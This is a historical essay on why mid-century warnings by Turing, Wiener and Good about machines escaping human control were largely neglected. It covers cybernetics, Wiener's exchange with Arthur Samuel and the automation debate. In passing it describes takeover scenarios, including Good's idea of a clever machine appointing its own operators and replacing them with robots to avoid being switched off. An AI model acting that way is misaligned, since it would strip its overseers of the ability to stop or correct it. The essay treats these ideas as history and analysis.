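# Why early warnings about thinking machines went largely unheeded for decades

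## The warnings, the silence that followed, and the rival explanations

Between 1947 and 1965, three mathematicians warned that thinking machines might escape their builders' control. Alan Turing had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936 and was programming one of the first at Manchester. Norbert Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded a new science of control and communication. I. J. Good, a statistician, had worked with Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War. For about half a century after their warnings, almost no research, money or regulation went to the danger. A few researchers took it up around 2000, and governments and large companies followed only in the 2010s and 2020s.

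In the same decades, artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make computers do what takes intelligence in people, grew into an established discipline with its own laboratories and journals. Lack of interest in the machines therefore cannot explain why the warnings went largely unheeded. The idea was not new to educated readers either. The English novelist Samuel Butler had argued in 1863 that people were building their own successors, and both Turing and Wiener cited him.

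### What the three men said

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a radio talk broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing (1951) argued that a digital computer can imitate any other calculating machine, so if a brain is a sort of machine, a large enough computer with the right program would behave like a brain. Nobody yet knew how to write the program, but Turing was inclined to believe that someone would. A machine that can think, he said, might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" People might stay in control by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but they would still feel humbled as a species. He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years, and called it "remote but not astronomically remote". He was blunter in another talk from about the same time, which lukeprog (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a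 timeline of early ideas about the danger. In that talk he concluded that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

It is debatable how seriously Turing meant this. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, a post on Oxford University Press's blog, argues that the passages satirize scaremongers, citing the reference to Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* and a remark that pigs or rats might also supersede us. The passages do contain jokes, but a few lines after the pigs and rats Turing called the new danger "certainly something which can give us anxiety", which reads as a plain statement. The BBC talk is weaker as a warning because Turing raised the prospect while explaining people's irrational reasons for rejecting thinking machines, and he asked nobody to do anything about it.

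Wiener's warning applied even to machines no cleverer than their makers. He developed it between 1950 and 1964 and summarized it in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, which *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). His argument there started from programs that learned to play checkers from the record of past games and, after ten to twenty hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed them. The programmer could in principle work out why the machine had made a move, though perhaps not until long after the game had ended. People control things by feedback, watching what happens and correcting it, so when a machine works faster than they can follow, the correction comes late or never. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity,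 whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in once such a machine has started, they need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they really want.

Four years later, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener retold a horror story about a magic monkey's paw that grants wishes. A father asks it for £200 and receives the money as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener expected learning machines to carry out instructions just as literally. He also doubted the popular remedy of the time, a failsafe device that makes a machine break down harmlessly, because an engineer can design one only against a danger that somebody has already recognised.

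Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, a forecast that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was still quoting in 1993, in *Technological Singularity*. Yet Good's monograph, the most famous of the early warnings, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

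Wiener, Good and Turing wanted different things from their audiences. An engineer who took Wiener seriously would have examined a machine's objective before switching it on, and kept a way to intervene. A government that took Good at his word might well have paid for faster research on ultraintelligent machines, with some thought to keeping them docile. Turing gave his listeners no instructions. These differences matter in judging whether anybody listened, because heeding Good could look like the opposite of heeding Wiener.

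### Control, jobs and weapons

A loss-of-control warning is a warning that machines may pursue ends their makers did not intend and cannot stop. In the 1940s and 1950s, it usually reached the public mixed with warnings about unemployment and nuclear weapons. According to Oxford University Press, British newspapers expressed fears that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and that thinking machines would make essential workers redundant. They also presented a computer of Turing's design as nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. Wiener mixed the subjects too. *God and Golem* mentions unemployment from automation in its preface, as an existing problem, and discusses nuclear war in the middle of a passage on machines that follow instructions literally.

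One way to distinguish loss-of-control warnings from others is to ask whether the machine does harm even when it does exactly what its owner wants. An automatic factory that replaces its workers and a missile that kills its target both do harm by working as intended. The bottle factory is different because it ruins the man who programmed it. By this test, much of Wiener's social criticism falls outside the loss-of-control category. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) set out to warn against the "purely selfish exploitation" of the new machines, which is a complaint about what some people do to others.

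Wiener also thought it quite likely that learning machines would come to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because humanity would probably not survive enough real nuclear wars to train it. If the rules for winning left out something the country cared about, such as its own survival, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country. The fault lies in the machine's objective, as in the bottle factory example, and a reader who took the passage only as a plea for disarmament would have missed this. Similarly, a government that set up a commission on automation and unemployment had listened to Wiener about jobs but had done nothing about control.

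### Cybernetics and artificial intelligence

The warnings fell between two sciences, one of which was cybernetics. Wiener named the field in 1947, from the Greek for a steersman, and defined it as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea was feedback. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and acts on the difference, and cyberneticians looked for similar loops in nerves, anti-aircraft guns and whole societies. Their conferences after the war brought together mathematicians, engineers, biologists, anthropologists and psychiatrists. Questions about purpose and control were therefore part of the subject from the start.

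Artificial intelligence got its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester organised it on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. From the late 1950s to the 1980s the dominant approach was symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Such a program might prove a theorem by applying rules of logic to formulas. Its programmer had written the rules and could read them, whereas Wiener's worry had begun with programs that adjusted themselves.

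AI winters are periods in which funding for AI and confidence in it fall sharply. The usual account includes two, one in the mid-1970s and one from the late 1980s into the early 1990s, though historians dispute whether the first counts as one.

### What it means to heed a warning

A warning can be "ignored" to different degrees. People can hear it, argue with it, investigate it, fund further investigation, or stop doing the dangerous thing. The scale below ranks these responses in five levels, and a warning may reach some of them without reaching the last. The examples for the top three levels come from climate science and genetics because early AI offers so few.

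| Level of response | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | People report or mention the warning | A magazine reviews Turing's 1951 radio talk |
| Reasoned reply | Somebody competent answers the argument | Arthur Samuel of IBM, author of a learning checkers program, publishes a refutation of Wiener in *Science* in 1960 |
| Research | Somebody investigates the danger or a remedy | Charles Keeling begins continuous measurements of carbon dioxide in the air in 1958 |
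| Lasting funding or institutions | The work no longer depends on one person's enthusiasm | Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 |
| Restriction | People limit or suspend the activity | Molecular biologists call for a voluntary halt to some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 |

Turing's talk shows that a warning can get public attention without being seriously discussed. According to Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, it was one of a series by British computer pioneers on the Third Programme, the BBC's highbrow service. A typical broadcast there drew around 90,000 listeners, an unusually large share of them academics and artists. The other speakers mostly played down talk of "electronic brains"; the physicist Douglas Hartree told listeners that the machine followed its instructions "literally and blindly". Jones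 could find only one review of any of the five talks. Its author, Martin Armstrong, disliked the idea of a thinking machine but made a point of saying that it did not frighten him. He objected that Turing had misused the word "think", which moved the discussion from the possibility of machines taking over to semantics.

There is very little higher up the scale. In 1970 Good hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, and wrote that "an association for considering it should be started", so he probably knew of none. He had also recognized that simply cutting the power might not work, because a clever machine could arrange the appointment of its own operators and later replace them with robots. The arguments never died out. For the years from 1966 to 1988, lukeprog lists six dates on which somebody added an idea about the danger, but two are for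 Good's ideas and another is based entirely on a novel. A list of ideas cannot prove that nobody funded research, but it does suggest that few people were keeping the subject going.

Loss-of-control warnings reached the first two levels early and then stayed there for decades, so the claim that needs explaining is narrower than "nobody listened".

### Six explanations and how to check them

At least six explanations could account for this, and several may be true. Each would lead us to expect different evidence in the letters, budgets, conference papers and newspapers of the time.

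Wiener's warning may have gone unheeded because he was isolated. He refused military work after the war, many colleagues thought him an eccentric, and cybernetics lost ground as AI rose. If this explanation is right, attention to his warning should have declined as he and his field lost standing. Turing and Good are a useful comparison because neither shared Wiener's quarrel with the military. If their warnings fared no better than his, isolation cannot be the main cause.

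A second possibility is that the debate about automation and jobs drew attention away from the question of control. If so, officials and journalists would have known Wiener's name well and quoted him on unemployment, but left out his other warnings. The question of control should also have received more attention once the jobs debate died down in the later 1960s.

The third explanation is that people may have believed the warning but had no practical way to work on the problem. Scientists look for questions on which they can make recognisable progress with the tools at hand. Turing admitted in 1951 that "we have nothing worth putting before a jury" on how to program a machine to think, and it is hard to design safeguards for a machine that nobody knows how to build. This explanation is much stronger if Good and others who took the danger seriously spent their working hours on something else,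 and if research began when usable methods appeared.

The most familiar explanation is probably failed forecasts. AI researchers promised too much, the AI winters came, and people then gave less weight to talk of superhuman machines because earlier predictions had been wrong. The timing makes this easy to test. If the explanation is right, researchers should have been more concerned in the optimistic years before the first winter than in the years after it. If researchers in the 1960s expected human-level machines within a generation and still did nothing about control, the winters may have prolonged the neglect but did not start it.

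Incentives are another possible explanation for the silence. A scientist whose salary depends on grants for building intelligent machines has reasons not to tell the funder that the machines may be uncontrollable. If such incentives kept researchers quiet, concern should have been higher in private than in print, and higher among outsiders and people with secure jobs than among people applying for money. If researchers were equally unworried in private, they were sincere, and self-interest explains much less.

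The last explanation is the stigma of science fiction, which Good had noticed himself. In the text that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, he found it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction", and added that science fiction sometimes deserves to be taken seriously. If stigma explains the neglect, scientists should have dismissed the warning by mentioning robots and novels instead of answering the argument, and those who raised it should have sounded apologetic. But nuclear war and epidemics also had lurid novels written about them, and both still acquired institutions, so stigma would need some further condition to have this effect.

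All six assume that the long neglect was odd. It may seem odd partly because of hindsight, since people now search the 1950s for warnings about AI and overlook the period's other alarms. If so, a fair sample of those alarms should include many that sounded just as serious, were also ignored, and turned out to be wrong.

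## Norbert Wiener's isolation and the decline of cybernetics

By the late 1930s, Wiener was near the top of his profession. Segal (1992), in *Norbert Wiener*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, credits him with "a virtual world preeminence" in a major part of mathematical analysis. During the Second World War he worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives, and Wiener developed a statistical method for predicting that position from an imperfect record of the aircraft's path. Cybernetics grew partly out of this work.

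After the war Wiener fell out with the military and then with his closest allies in cybernetics, and the founders of AI kept their distance from him. If this isolation explains the neglect of his warning, the warning should have received less attention after the quarrels. If the decline of cybernetics explains the neglect, cyberneticians should have worked on the warning for as long as they had money and institutions.

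### Wiener's quarrels

Wiener's trouble with the military began when a scientist working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked for a copy of one of his wartime reports. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, giving out scientific information was no longer "a necessarily innocent act". He wrote that guided missiles could serve only to "kill foreign civilians indiscriminately", and that he did not expect to publish any more work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He admitted that his refusal was mostly a gesture, because the company could get the report from the government.

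The letter was about weapons that work as intended, so it was not a warning about losing control of machines. But it affected Wiener's position later, because the armed services paid for much of the American research on computers and control over the next two decades. The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) shows how easily that money could start a project. McCarthy recalled that he and Minsky had just decided they wanted an AI project at MIT when Jerome Wiesner, the head of the electronics research laboratory, came down the hall. They asked him for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a keypunch. Wiesner also offered six graduate students, whom he had already promised to support from a large military contract. Wiener taught at MIT too, but he had ruled himself out of such funding.

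Wiener was not an outcast, however. The *Atlantic*'s editor introduced his indignation as "typical of many American scientists" who had served their country in the war. According to Segal, Wiesner himself sometimes came to the seminar Wiener sponsored for Boston-area scientists and engineers.

Wiener's break with his allies did more damage. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, chaired the main conferences on cybernetics. In 1943 he and Walter Pitts, a young logician, had published a mathematical account of how a network of nerve cells might produce what people experience as an idea. Wiener cut off relations with both men in the winter of 1951–52, around the time McCulloch moved to MIT. To explain the break, Umpleby (2008), in *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States*, cites Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman's biography, *Dark Hero of the Information Age* (2005). Conway and Siegelman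 trace it to a private accusation, which they believe was false, that McCulloch's younger associates had seduced one of Wiener's daughters. They also report that the FBI kept a file on Wiener and took an interest in his politics.

Wiener's break with McCulloch and Pitts separated him from the people best placed to connect his ideas with research on the brain, and FBI attention may have made some officials wary of him. But neither the break nor the FBI's attention had anything to do with machines escaping control. There is little reason to think that McCulloch and Pitts would have taken up the warning anyway, since they were interested in how the nervous system works.

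The best-known sign of Wiener's isolation is McCarthy's choice of the name "artificial intelligence" for his own field. McCarthy explained the choice in a review of a book on the sociology of AI (McCarthy 1989, *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, draft dated June 1989). *John McCarthy and the ‘AI’ schism from ‘cybernetics’* reproduces the passage, in which he wrote that one reason for inventing the term was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought cyberneticians were wrong to concentrate on analog feedback, in which a device responds to a continuously varying signal, as a thermostat does. He also wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener "as a guru or having to argue with him". Minsky, who knew Wiener, had told McCarthy that Wiener had not influenced him either, because he disagreed with Wiener's ideas.

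McCarthy was writing more than thirty years after the event, and he gave this as only one of his reasons. In 2007 he told the Computer History Museum that "I had to call it something", and did not bring up Wiener at that point. The same interview suggests another motive. McCarthy had been disappointed that so few contributors to a volume of papers on automata he collected with Shannon wrote about intelligence, and a blunter name would have made clear what he wanted. Even if we take the 1989 account at face value, McCarthy objected to Wiener's technical approach and personality, and did not mention the warning.

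The dislike was mutual. In 1954 Wiener wrote to the economist Charles Holt and to Herbert Simon, who soon became one of the founders of AI, and bluntly dismissed their economic work. After the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, Umpleby writes, people interested in cybernetics and people interested in AI "had little interaction". This separation was probably the most important effect of the quarrels. A student could learn AI in the 1960s without being taught anything Wiener had written about purpose and control.

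### Fame

Wiener had a large audience outside the AI laboratories. *Cybernetics* (1948), a difficult, heavily mathematical book, became a surprise bestseller, and he followed it with *The Human Use of Human Beings* for general readers. He also tried to reach people with power, and in 1949 he wrote to the union leader Walter Reuther about automatic factories.

That same year *The New York Times* asked him for an article on what "the ultimate machine age" would be like. According to Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, the editor turned down the first draft and asked for another. In the second, Wiener wrote that machines would do what people asked them to "and not what we ought to ask them to do". The editor then wanted to combine the best of the two drafts. Wiener thought this impractical and declined, so the article did not appear. It would have brought the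 loss-of-control warning to a mass readership a decade early, and it seems to have failed because of editing rather than any objection to the argument.

Ten years later, on 17 May 1959, the *Times* did put the warning in a headline, "Mankind Warned of Machine Peril", with a subheading about robot brains that could destroy their creators and users (Hong, 2004, *Man and Machine in the 1960s*). In January 1961 *Harper's* published a comic poem by Felicia Lamport, "A Sigh for Cybernetics", in which thinking machines commit such "gross misdemeanors" that scientists fear they will "make mincemeat of Wieners". The rhyme only works if readers of a general magazine knew who Wiener was and what worried him. Hong adds that *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener's last book on the subject, was widely read and reviewed, and it won a National Book Award in 1965. President Johnson had presented Wiener with the National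 Medal of Science in January 1964, two months before Wiener died.

Attention to the warning grew after the quarrels. The headline came twelve years after the *Atlantic* letter and more than seven years after Wiener's break with McCulloch.

Fame may have hurt Wiener's standing with specialists. Segal, a mathematician, judged that Wiener never returned to mathematics at his pre-war level and that his later works largely consolidated and popularized earlier ones. McCarthy did not mean "guru" as a compliment, and an engineer could admire Wiener as a public figure without feeling any need to answer him.

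### The exchange with Arthur Samuel

At least one specialist replied to Wiener's 1959 lecture. *Science* printed the lecture and later the reply, so both sides of the argument appeared in one of the world's most widely read scientific journals.

Wiener began by disputing the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He thought this mattered because people drew the comforting conclusion that a machine must always remain subject to its maker. His counterexample was a game-playing program that learns. A simple program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and mobility, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest total, so an opponent soon learns its habits. A learning program periodically stops to work out which weights would have best matched the games that were won, and continues with those.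 IBM's checkers program had improved in this way, and Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of the people who made them.

He then compared the machine's owner with a slaveholder, who wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to be useful and obedient. Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and he thought clever Greek slaves must often have dominated duller Roman masters. He believed the takeover that Samuel Butler had foreseen would come nearer as machines operated at a higher level.

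Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied on 16 September 1960. In the extract given by Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie, it does not work by magic" and has no will. He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, only what people put into a machine comes out of it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. Samuel wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or in the idea that human will is an illusion.

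Samuel had restated the view that Wiener set out to refute, and both men used the same program as evidence. They agreed on how it worked. Samuel had chosen the factors and the method of adjusting the weights, so in one sense he had put everything in, but he could not have predicted what weights the program would arrive at or what moves it would make. The dispute depends on whether "put in" means specifying the procedure or foreseeing the result.

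The danger Wiener described depends on human foresight. The machines in his bottle factory have no will and do what they are told, yet the owner still goes bankrupt. Samuel comes close to conceding the point when he refers to subsidiary intentions, since a machine may derive by rule an intention that the programmer would have rejected. He does not answer this objection in the surviving extract.

But Samuel had good reason to be unimpressed by Wiener's argument. A program that beats its author at checkers has escaped his control only in the sense that he cannot predict its moves. It can do nothing except play checkers, and he can switch it off. In little more than a page, Wiener moved from this example to machines dominating people, relying partly on analogies to slaves, genies and a sorcerer's apprentice. He did not explain how a machine would acquire the wider abilities it would need. His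 article ends by asking scientists to "exert the full strength of our imagination" about where new techniques may lead, which gave them little specific research to pursue.

Samuel's employer, IBM, had an interest in the outcome. McCarthy told the Computer History Museum that IBM had at some point replaced the word "computer" with "data processing machines" because this frightened customers less, and that in 1959 the company decided AI was a bad idea and stopped working on it. This is a reason to be cautious about reassurance from IBM, though there is no evidence that anybody told Samuel what to write. He held the same view for years, and he began *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), an article for social scientists, by declaring AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

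Samuel also became the expert the press turned to. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long feature for the business magazine *Fortune*, identified three fears about computers: that they would cause mass unemployment, that they would become intelligent enough to reduce humans to an inferior role, and that humans would hand over decisions they ought to make themselves. Samuel was the article's main source on the second fear. He expected that programs would one day instruct machines to modify their own rules, and even to design and build more powerful machines. He thus accepted a main premise of the intelligence explosion argument a year before Good published it. He was not alarmed, because he thought that a machine could do none of this until people had shown it how, and that learning how to show it would increase their own understanding and, with it, their control.

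Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that adjusted its own connections. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had already built a small device of this general type, the Perceptron, which learned to recognise letters and numbers by strengthening the connections that led to successful responses. Samuel thought the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain was about the same as the chance that every American would have a heart attack on the same night. His case was weak here, because if engineers could get intelligent behaviour by training a network, without first understanding how to produce it, they would not gain the understanding that was supposed to guarantee control. The most capable AI systems of the 2020s are networks trained in roughly this way.

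Burck supported Samuel with another source's estimate that a copy of the brain, at 5 cents a cell and a cent a connection, would cost more than $1 quintillion. But Burck had put the brain at about 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which comes to roughly $10 billion. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, the highest number he mentioned, the cost would be about $1 trillion. The printed figure was therefore between a million and a hundred million times too high, but it supported the comfortable conclusion, and nobody seems to have checked it.

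On the third fear, *Fortune* returned to something like Wiener's argument. David Johnson, of the University of Washington, and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist, had written in *Science* that military computers might react too fast for the officers nominally in charge to make any judgment. They advised against letting machines make decisions about people "until we can determine more perfectly what we want from the machines". Burck called the warnings one-sided but said that only fools would not pause over them. But he took the warnings themselves as evidence that others were unlikely to overlook the message, and said that military and computer experts were already studying the problem of speed.

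By the end of 1964, the loss-of-control warning had appeared more than once in *Science*, a named expert had rejected it there, and a leading business magazine had published an assessment of it. Turing's broadcast had received a single review, and Good was still wishing for an association in 1970. Wiener's warning got the fullest hearing of the three, although he was the most isolated, at least from the people who built the machines.

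### Why cybernetics faded

Meanwhile, cybernetics was still growing. It had taken shape at the conferences that McCulloch chaired between 1946 and 1953, which the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation paid for. In 1958 Heinz von Foerster, who had edited the conference proceedings, founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, and it became the leading American centre for cybernetics. Military agencies sponsored meetings on self-organizing systems, and Hong describes von Foerster's laboratory as "fully supported by the military".

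Although Wiener, who began the field, refused military money, the American Society for Cybernetics grew out of the Cold War. It was founded in 1964, eleven years after the last Macy conference. Umpleby explains that the Soviet government was spending generously on cybernetics because some people there hoped it would provide a theory for running a planned economy. People in Washington, who had recently worried about a "missile gap", began to worry about a "cybernetics gap". A Washington luncheon club whose members included men from the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA, IBM and the computer maker Univac founded the society, and the National Science Foundation helped it start a journal. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, a 2017 review by David Auerbach in Issues in Science and Technology, credits the CIA itself with creating the society.

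The society did not turn cybernetics into a normal academic discipline. Universities set up a few programmes, but most closed when their founders retired or died, partly because established departments felt threatened by a subject that crossed their boundaries. Umpleby thinks the deeper problem was that cyberneticians never agreed on fundamentals. He cites Eric Dent, who identified eight ways in which the systems sciences departed from classical science, such as treating causes as circular or including the observer in what is observed. Each group adopted a different combination, so they could not agree on which questions were important. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, who had attended the Macy conferences, told the society in 1968 that she and her colleagues had hoped for a common language in which different disciplines could work together, but that "the whole thing fragmented."

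Popularity made this worse. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the historian Ronald Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) presents cybernetics as at once a field of study, a worldview, a buzzword, a fad and a theory of automation. Benjamin Peters's review of the book, *The Cybernetics Moment, or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age*, mentions long-running disputes over whether cybernetics was merely a "glamor science" burdened with new words. Its place in science fiction did not help its standing. Auerbach contrasts cybernetics with Shannon's information theory, which measures how much uncertainty a message removes and ignores what the message means. Shannon's theory was much narrower, and its equations were still useful to engineers after the excitement had passed.

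Von Foerster's laboratory lost its funding in the early 1970s because of the Mansfield Amendment, which Congress passed during the Vietnam War to stop the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct military purpose. He retired in 1976. Umpleby, who took his doctorate at Illinois and was later president of the cybernetics society, saw this loss up close and may give it more weight than an outsider would. The leading AI laboratories also depended on defence money and survived, so the amendment cannot be the whole explanation. According to Kline, the field was already fading by the end of the 1960s, as its leading figures died and a less sympathetic generation replaced them.

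Segal describes the decline more kindly, saying that cybernetics receded because particular fields absorbed its ideas. According to Umpleby, Wiener's own branch became part of electrical engineering, which may have been the worst place for his warning. A control engineer takes the desired temperature or speed as given and designs a system to reach and maintain it. Wiener was asking whether the owner had set the right target, and improving the control system does not help answer that question.

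The order of events also counts against the decline of cybernetics as the main cause. Samuel rejected the warning in 1960, when the field was still expanding, and it collapsed a decade or more later. The collapse could help explain why so few people revived the warning in the 1970s and 1980s.

### What cyberneticians worked on instead

Cyberneticians had about fifteen years in which they could have investigated the danger. They had a well-funded laboratory for all of that time and a society and a journal for part of it, and their founder had told them what to look for.

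Cyberneticians probably came closest to discussing machines escaping control at a 1964 conference on the social impact of cybernetics at Georgetown University. The rest of Umpleby's history contains almost nothing on the subject. At the society's own first conference, in 1967, Mead suggested that cyberneticians apply their knowledge of communication to the way they talked to each other. In 1974 von Foerster introduced "second-order cybernetics", which studies the observer as well as the system observed, and it strongly influenced family therapy in the following years. The society held no meetings in the late 1970s, when a dispute among its officers produced a rival organisation. After it recovered, it arranged discussions with Soviet scientists and, as communism collapsed, symposia on reforming socialist societies. In 1987 its members decided to concentrate almost entirely on second-order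 cybernetics, and membership fell to about a hundred.

In the late 1990s some cyberneticians held meetings in Washington on the Year 2000 problem, the fear that programs which stored years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. They were worried about faulty machines, not about machines that pursue the wrong purpose.

Umpleby says he concentrates on the biological and social branches of cybernetics, so he may have left out relevant work by engineers. But that focus does not easily explain the omission in the case of the laboratory and the society, whose history he knew at first hand. Von Foerster is an especially useful comparison with Wiener because he had the staff, students and military support that Wiener lacked, and he used them to study self-organization and perception. If a well-connected cybernetician with a laboratory did not take up the question, better relations with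 the Pentagon would probably not have led Wiener to found a research programme on it.

Institutions were open to some worries about computers. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) records that the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, had a special interest group on computers and society from 1969. In West Germany, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker predicted in 1968 that computers would transform life within decades, and asked how people could keep their "freedom from the control of anonymous powers". He could have meant governments and companies as easily as machines. He soon became the founding director of a Max Planck Institute on life in a scientific and technical world. Public bodies were willing to pay for work on the social effects of computing, but cyberneticians did not use the opportunity to press Wiener's question about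 control.

### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union seems a good test of both explanations because cybernetics had a different history there. Soviet ideologists denounced it in the early 1950s as a bourgeois pseudoscience, but the authorities reversed their position within a few years. Segal describes the acceptance as delayed "but eventually enthusiastic", and credits it with important mathematical work on control and on the long-run behaviour of changing systems. Soviet planners also tried to build nationwide computer networks, the subject of a book by Peters. Wiener's refusal to work on American missiles would probably not have counted against him in Moscow. If his isolation or the weakness of his field had been the obstacle, Soviet scientists should have been the most likely to develop his warning.

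Neither Segal nor Umpleby mentions any Soviet work on loss of control. This is weak evidence that none existed, since both wrote mainly about the United States and their brief accounts in English could easily have left out a debate in Russian. Soviet scientists also could not safely tell the government that its machines might pursue the wrong ends, because the state supported cybernetics in the hope of using it to control an economy. Even a theory of ethics could cause difficulty. When American and Soviet researchers met to discuss cybernetics in the 1980s, Umpleby recalls, the Soviet side objected to the participation of Vladimir Lefebvre, an émigré whose theory of two systems of ethical thinking the government did not accept.

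Money and official favour were not enough to produce Soviet research on Wiener's warning, or at least not any that Western historians noticed. In the United States, news of Soviet spending raised fears of falling behind, and officials responded by increasing support for cybernetics. There is no sign that they considered Wiener's warnings about it.

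## The automation debate of 1949 to 1966

Wiener's warning about jobs received much more attention than his warning about control. In 1949 he was trying to warn union leaders about automatic factories, and by 1965 the United States had a national commission on automation with a staff of two dozen. If this debate drew attention away from the control question, there should be evidence of someone who was ready to take up that question but turned to jobs instead.

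### Wiener's letter to Walter Reuther

Wiener wrote to Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers (UAW), on 13 August 1949 because a large corporation had asked him for advice on whether to start making automatic control devices. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, Wiener (1949) explained that he could have told the company to build a small, cheap, fast computer, feed it readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers, and let it drive other machinery, with sensors sending the machinery's position back to the computer. He said this would lead to "the factory without employees", such as an automated automobile assembly line. Under existing management, he thought, the resulting unemployment "can only be disastrous". He guessed that the crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war forced industry to replace workers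 who had gone into the services.

Wiener had refused to help the company, but he expected others to have the same idea soon, so he offered Reuther a choice. The union could make the machines itself and keep the profits for labour, or it could aim for "complete suppression" of the ideas. Wiener promised to support either course without payment. Suppression would have counted as restriction, the highest level on the scale of responses, and he was willing to consider it for a machine that would work exactly as its owner intended.

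Wiener's letter to Reuther does not mention machines that pursue the wrong purpose, although he included that idea in an article he drafted for *The New York Times* the same year. He used the comparison with slavery that later formed part of his argument about control, but only to tell Reuther that workers who compete with slaves, "human or mechanical", must accept slaves' conditions. Wiener himself left out the question of control, presumably because he was asking a union for help with something unions deal with.

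His earlier approaches to the unions had failed, but this one led to a correspondence. The Walter P. Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) lists a folder of letters from 1949 to 1952 on labour and automated manufacturing. In the mid-1950s Reuther and six other officials of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, the UAW's federation, spoke at a conference on automation. A socialist who reviewed the proceedings, in an article held by the Marxists Internet Archive, thought the conference was mainly meant to press the US Congress to investigate automation's effects on the economy. By then the UAW had noticed that Ford, General Motors and Chrysler were all installing automatic machinery. It concluded in a report, quoted in another article in the same archive, that the union must give careful attention to "manpower displacement problems".

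The car companies were buying such machines, so Reuther would have had reason to worry about automation even if Wiener had never written. Other unions worried too. In *Labor Convention*, a *Harvard Crimson* report, Wagner (1963) called automation the central concern of that November's convention of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Its president, George Meany, told the delegates that automation offered "no element of blessing".

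### Cybernation and the Triple Revolution

The social scientist Donald Michael introduced the word "cybernation" for automation controlled by computers. The word recalled Wiener's cybernetics, but Michael used it in forecasts about work. In his book *The Next Generation*, he predicted that within ten to twenty years cybernation would "disrupt the whole labor market, from executives to menials". The sociologist Daniel Bell quoted and attacked this prediction in *The New York Review of Books* in August 1965.

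Bell's main target was a memorandum that the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent to President Johnson in March 1964, the month Wiener died. Its signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner, and Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*. They believed that three revolutions were happening at once, in cybernation, weapons and human rights, and concentrated on the first.

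The signers started from the fact that most people can buy things only because they have jobs. They argued that computers joined to self-regulating machines could produce almost without limit while needing less and less labour, so wages would no longer distribute what the machines made. People without jobs would buy less, which would put others out of work, and poverty would persist although the country could produce enough for everybody. The signers cited an unemployment rate that had stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the 1960s. They thought the official rate understated unemployment, and estimated that more than 8 million people wanted jobs and had none, twice the official figure. They concluded that the government should guarantee every individual and family an adequate income "as a matter of right".

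Some of their language comes close to a warning about control. They wrote that cybernation was already reorganizing the economic and social system "to meet its own needs", and that Americans were "being swept along" by revolutions they assumed they had under control. But the machines in the memorandum do what their owners bought them to do, and the harm comes from owners needing fewer workers. The signers wanted more of these machines, and called for the "planned expansion of cybernation" and for public agencies to encourage it.

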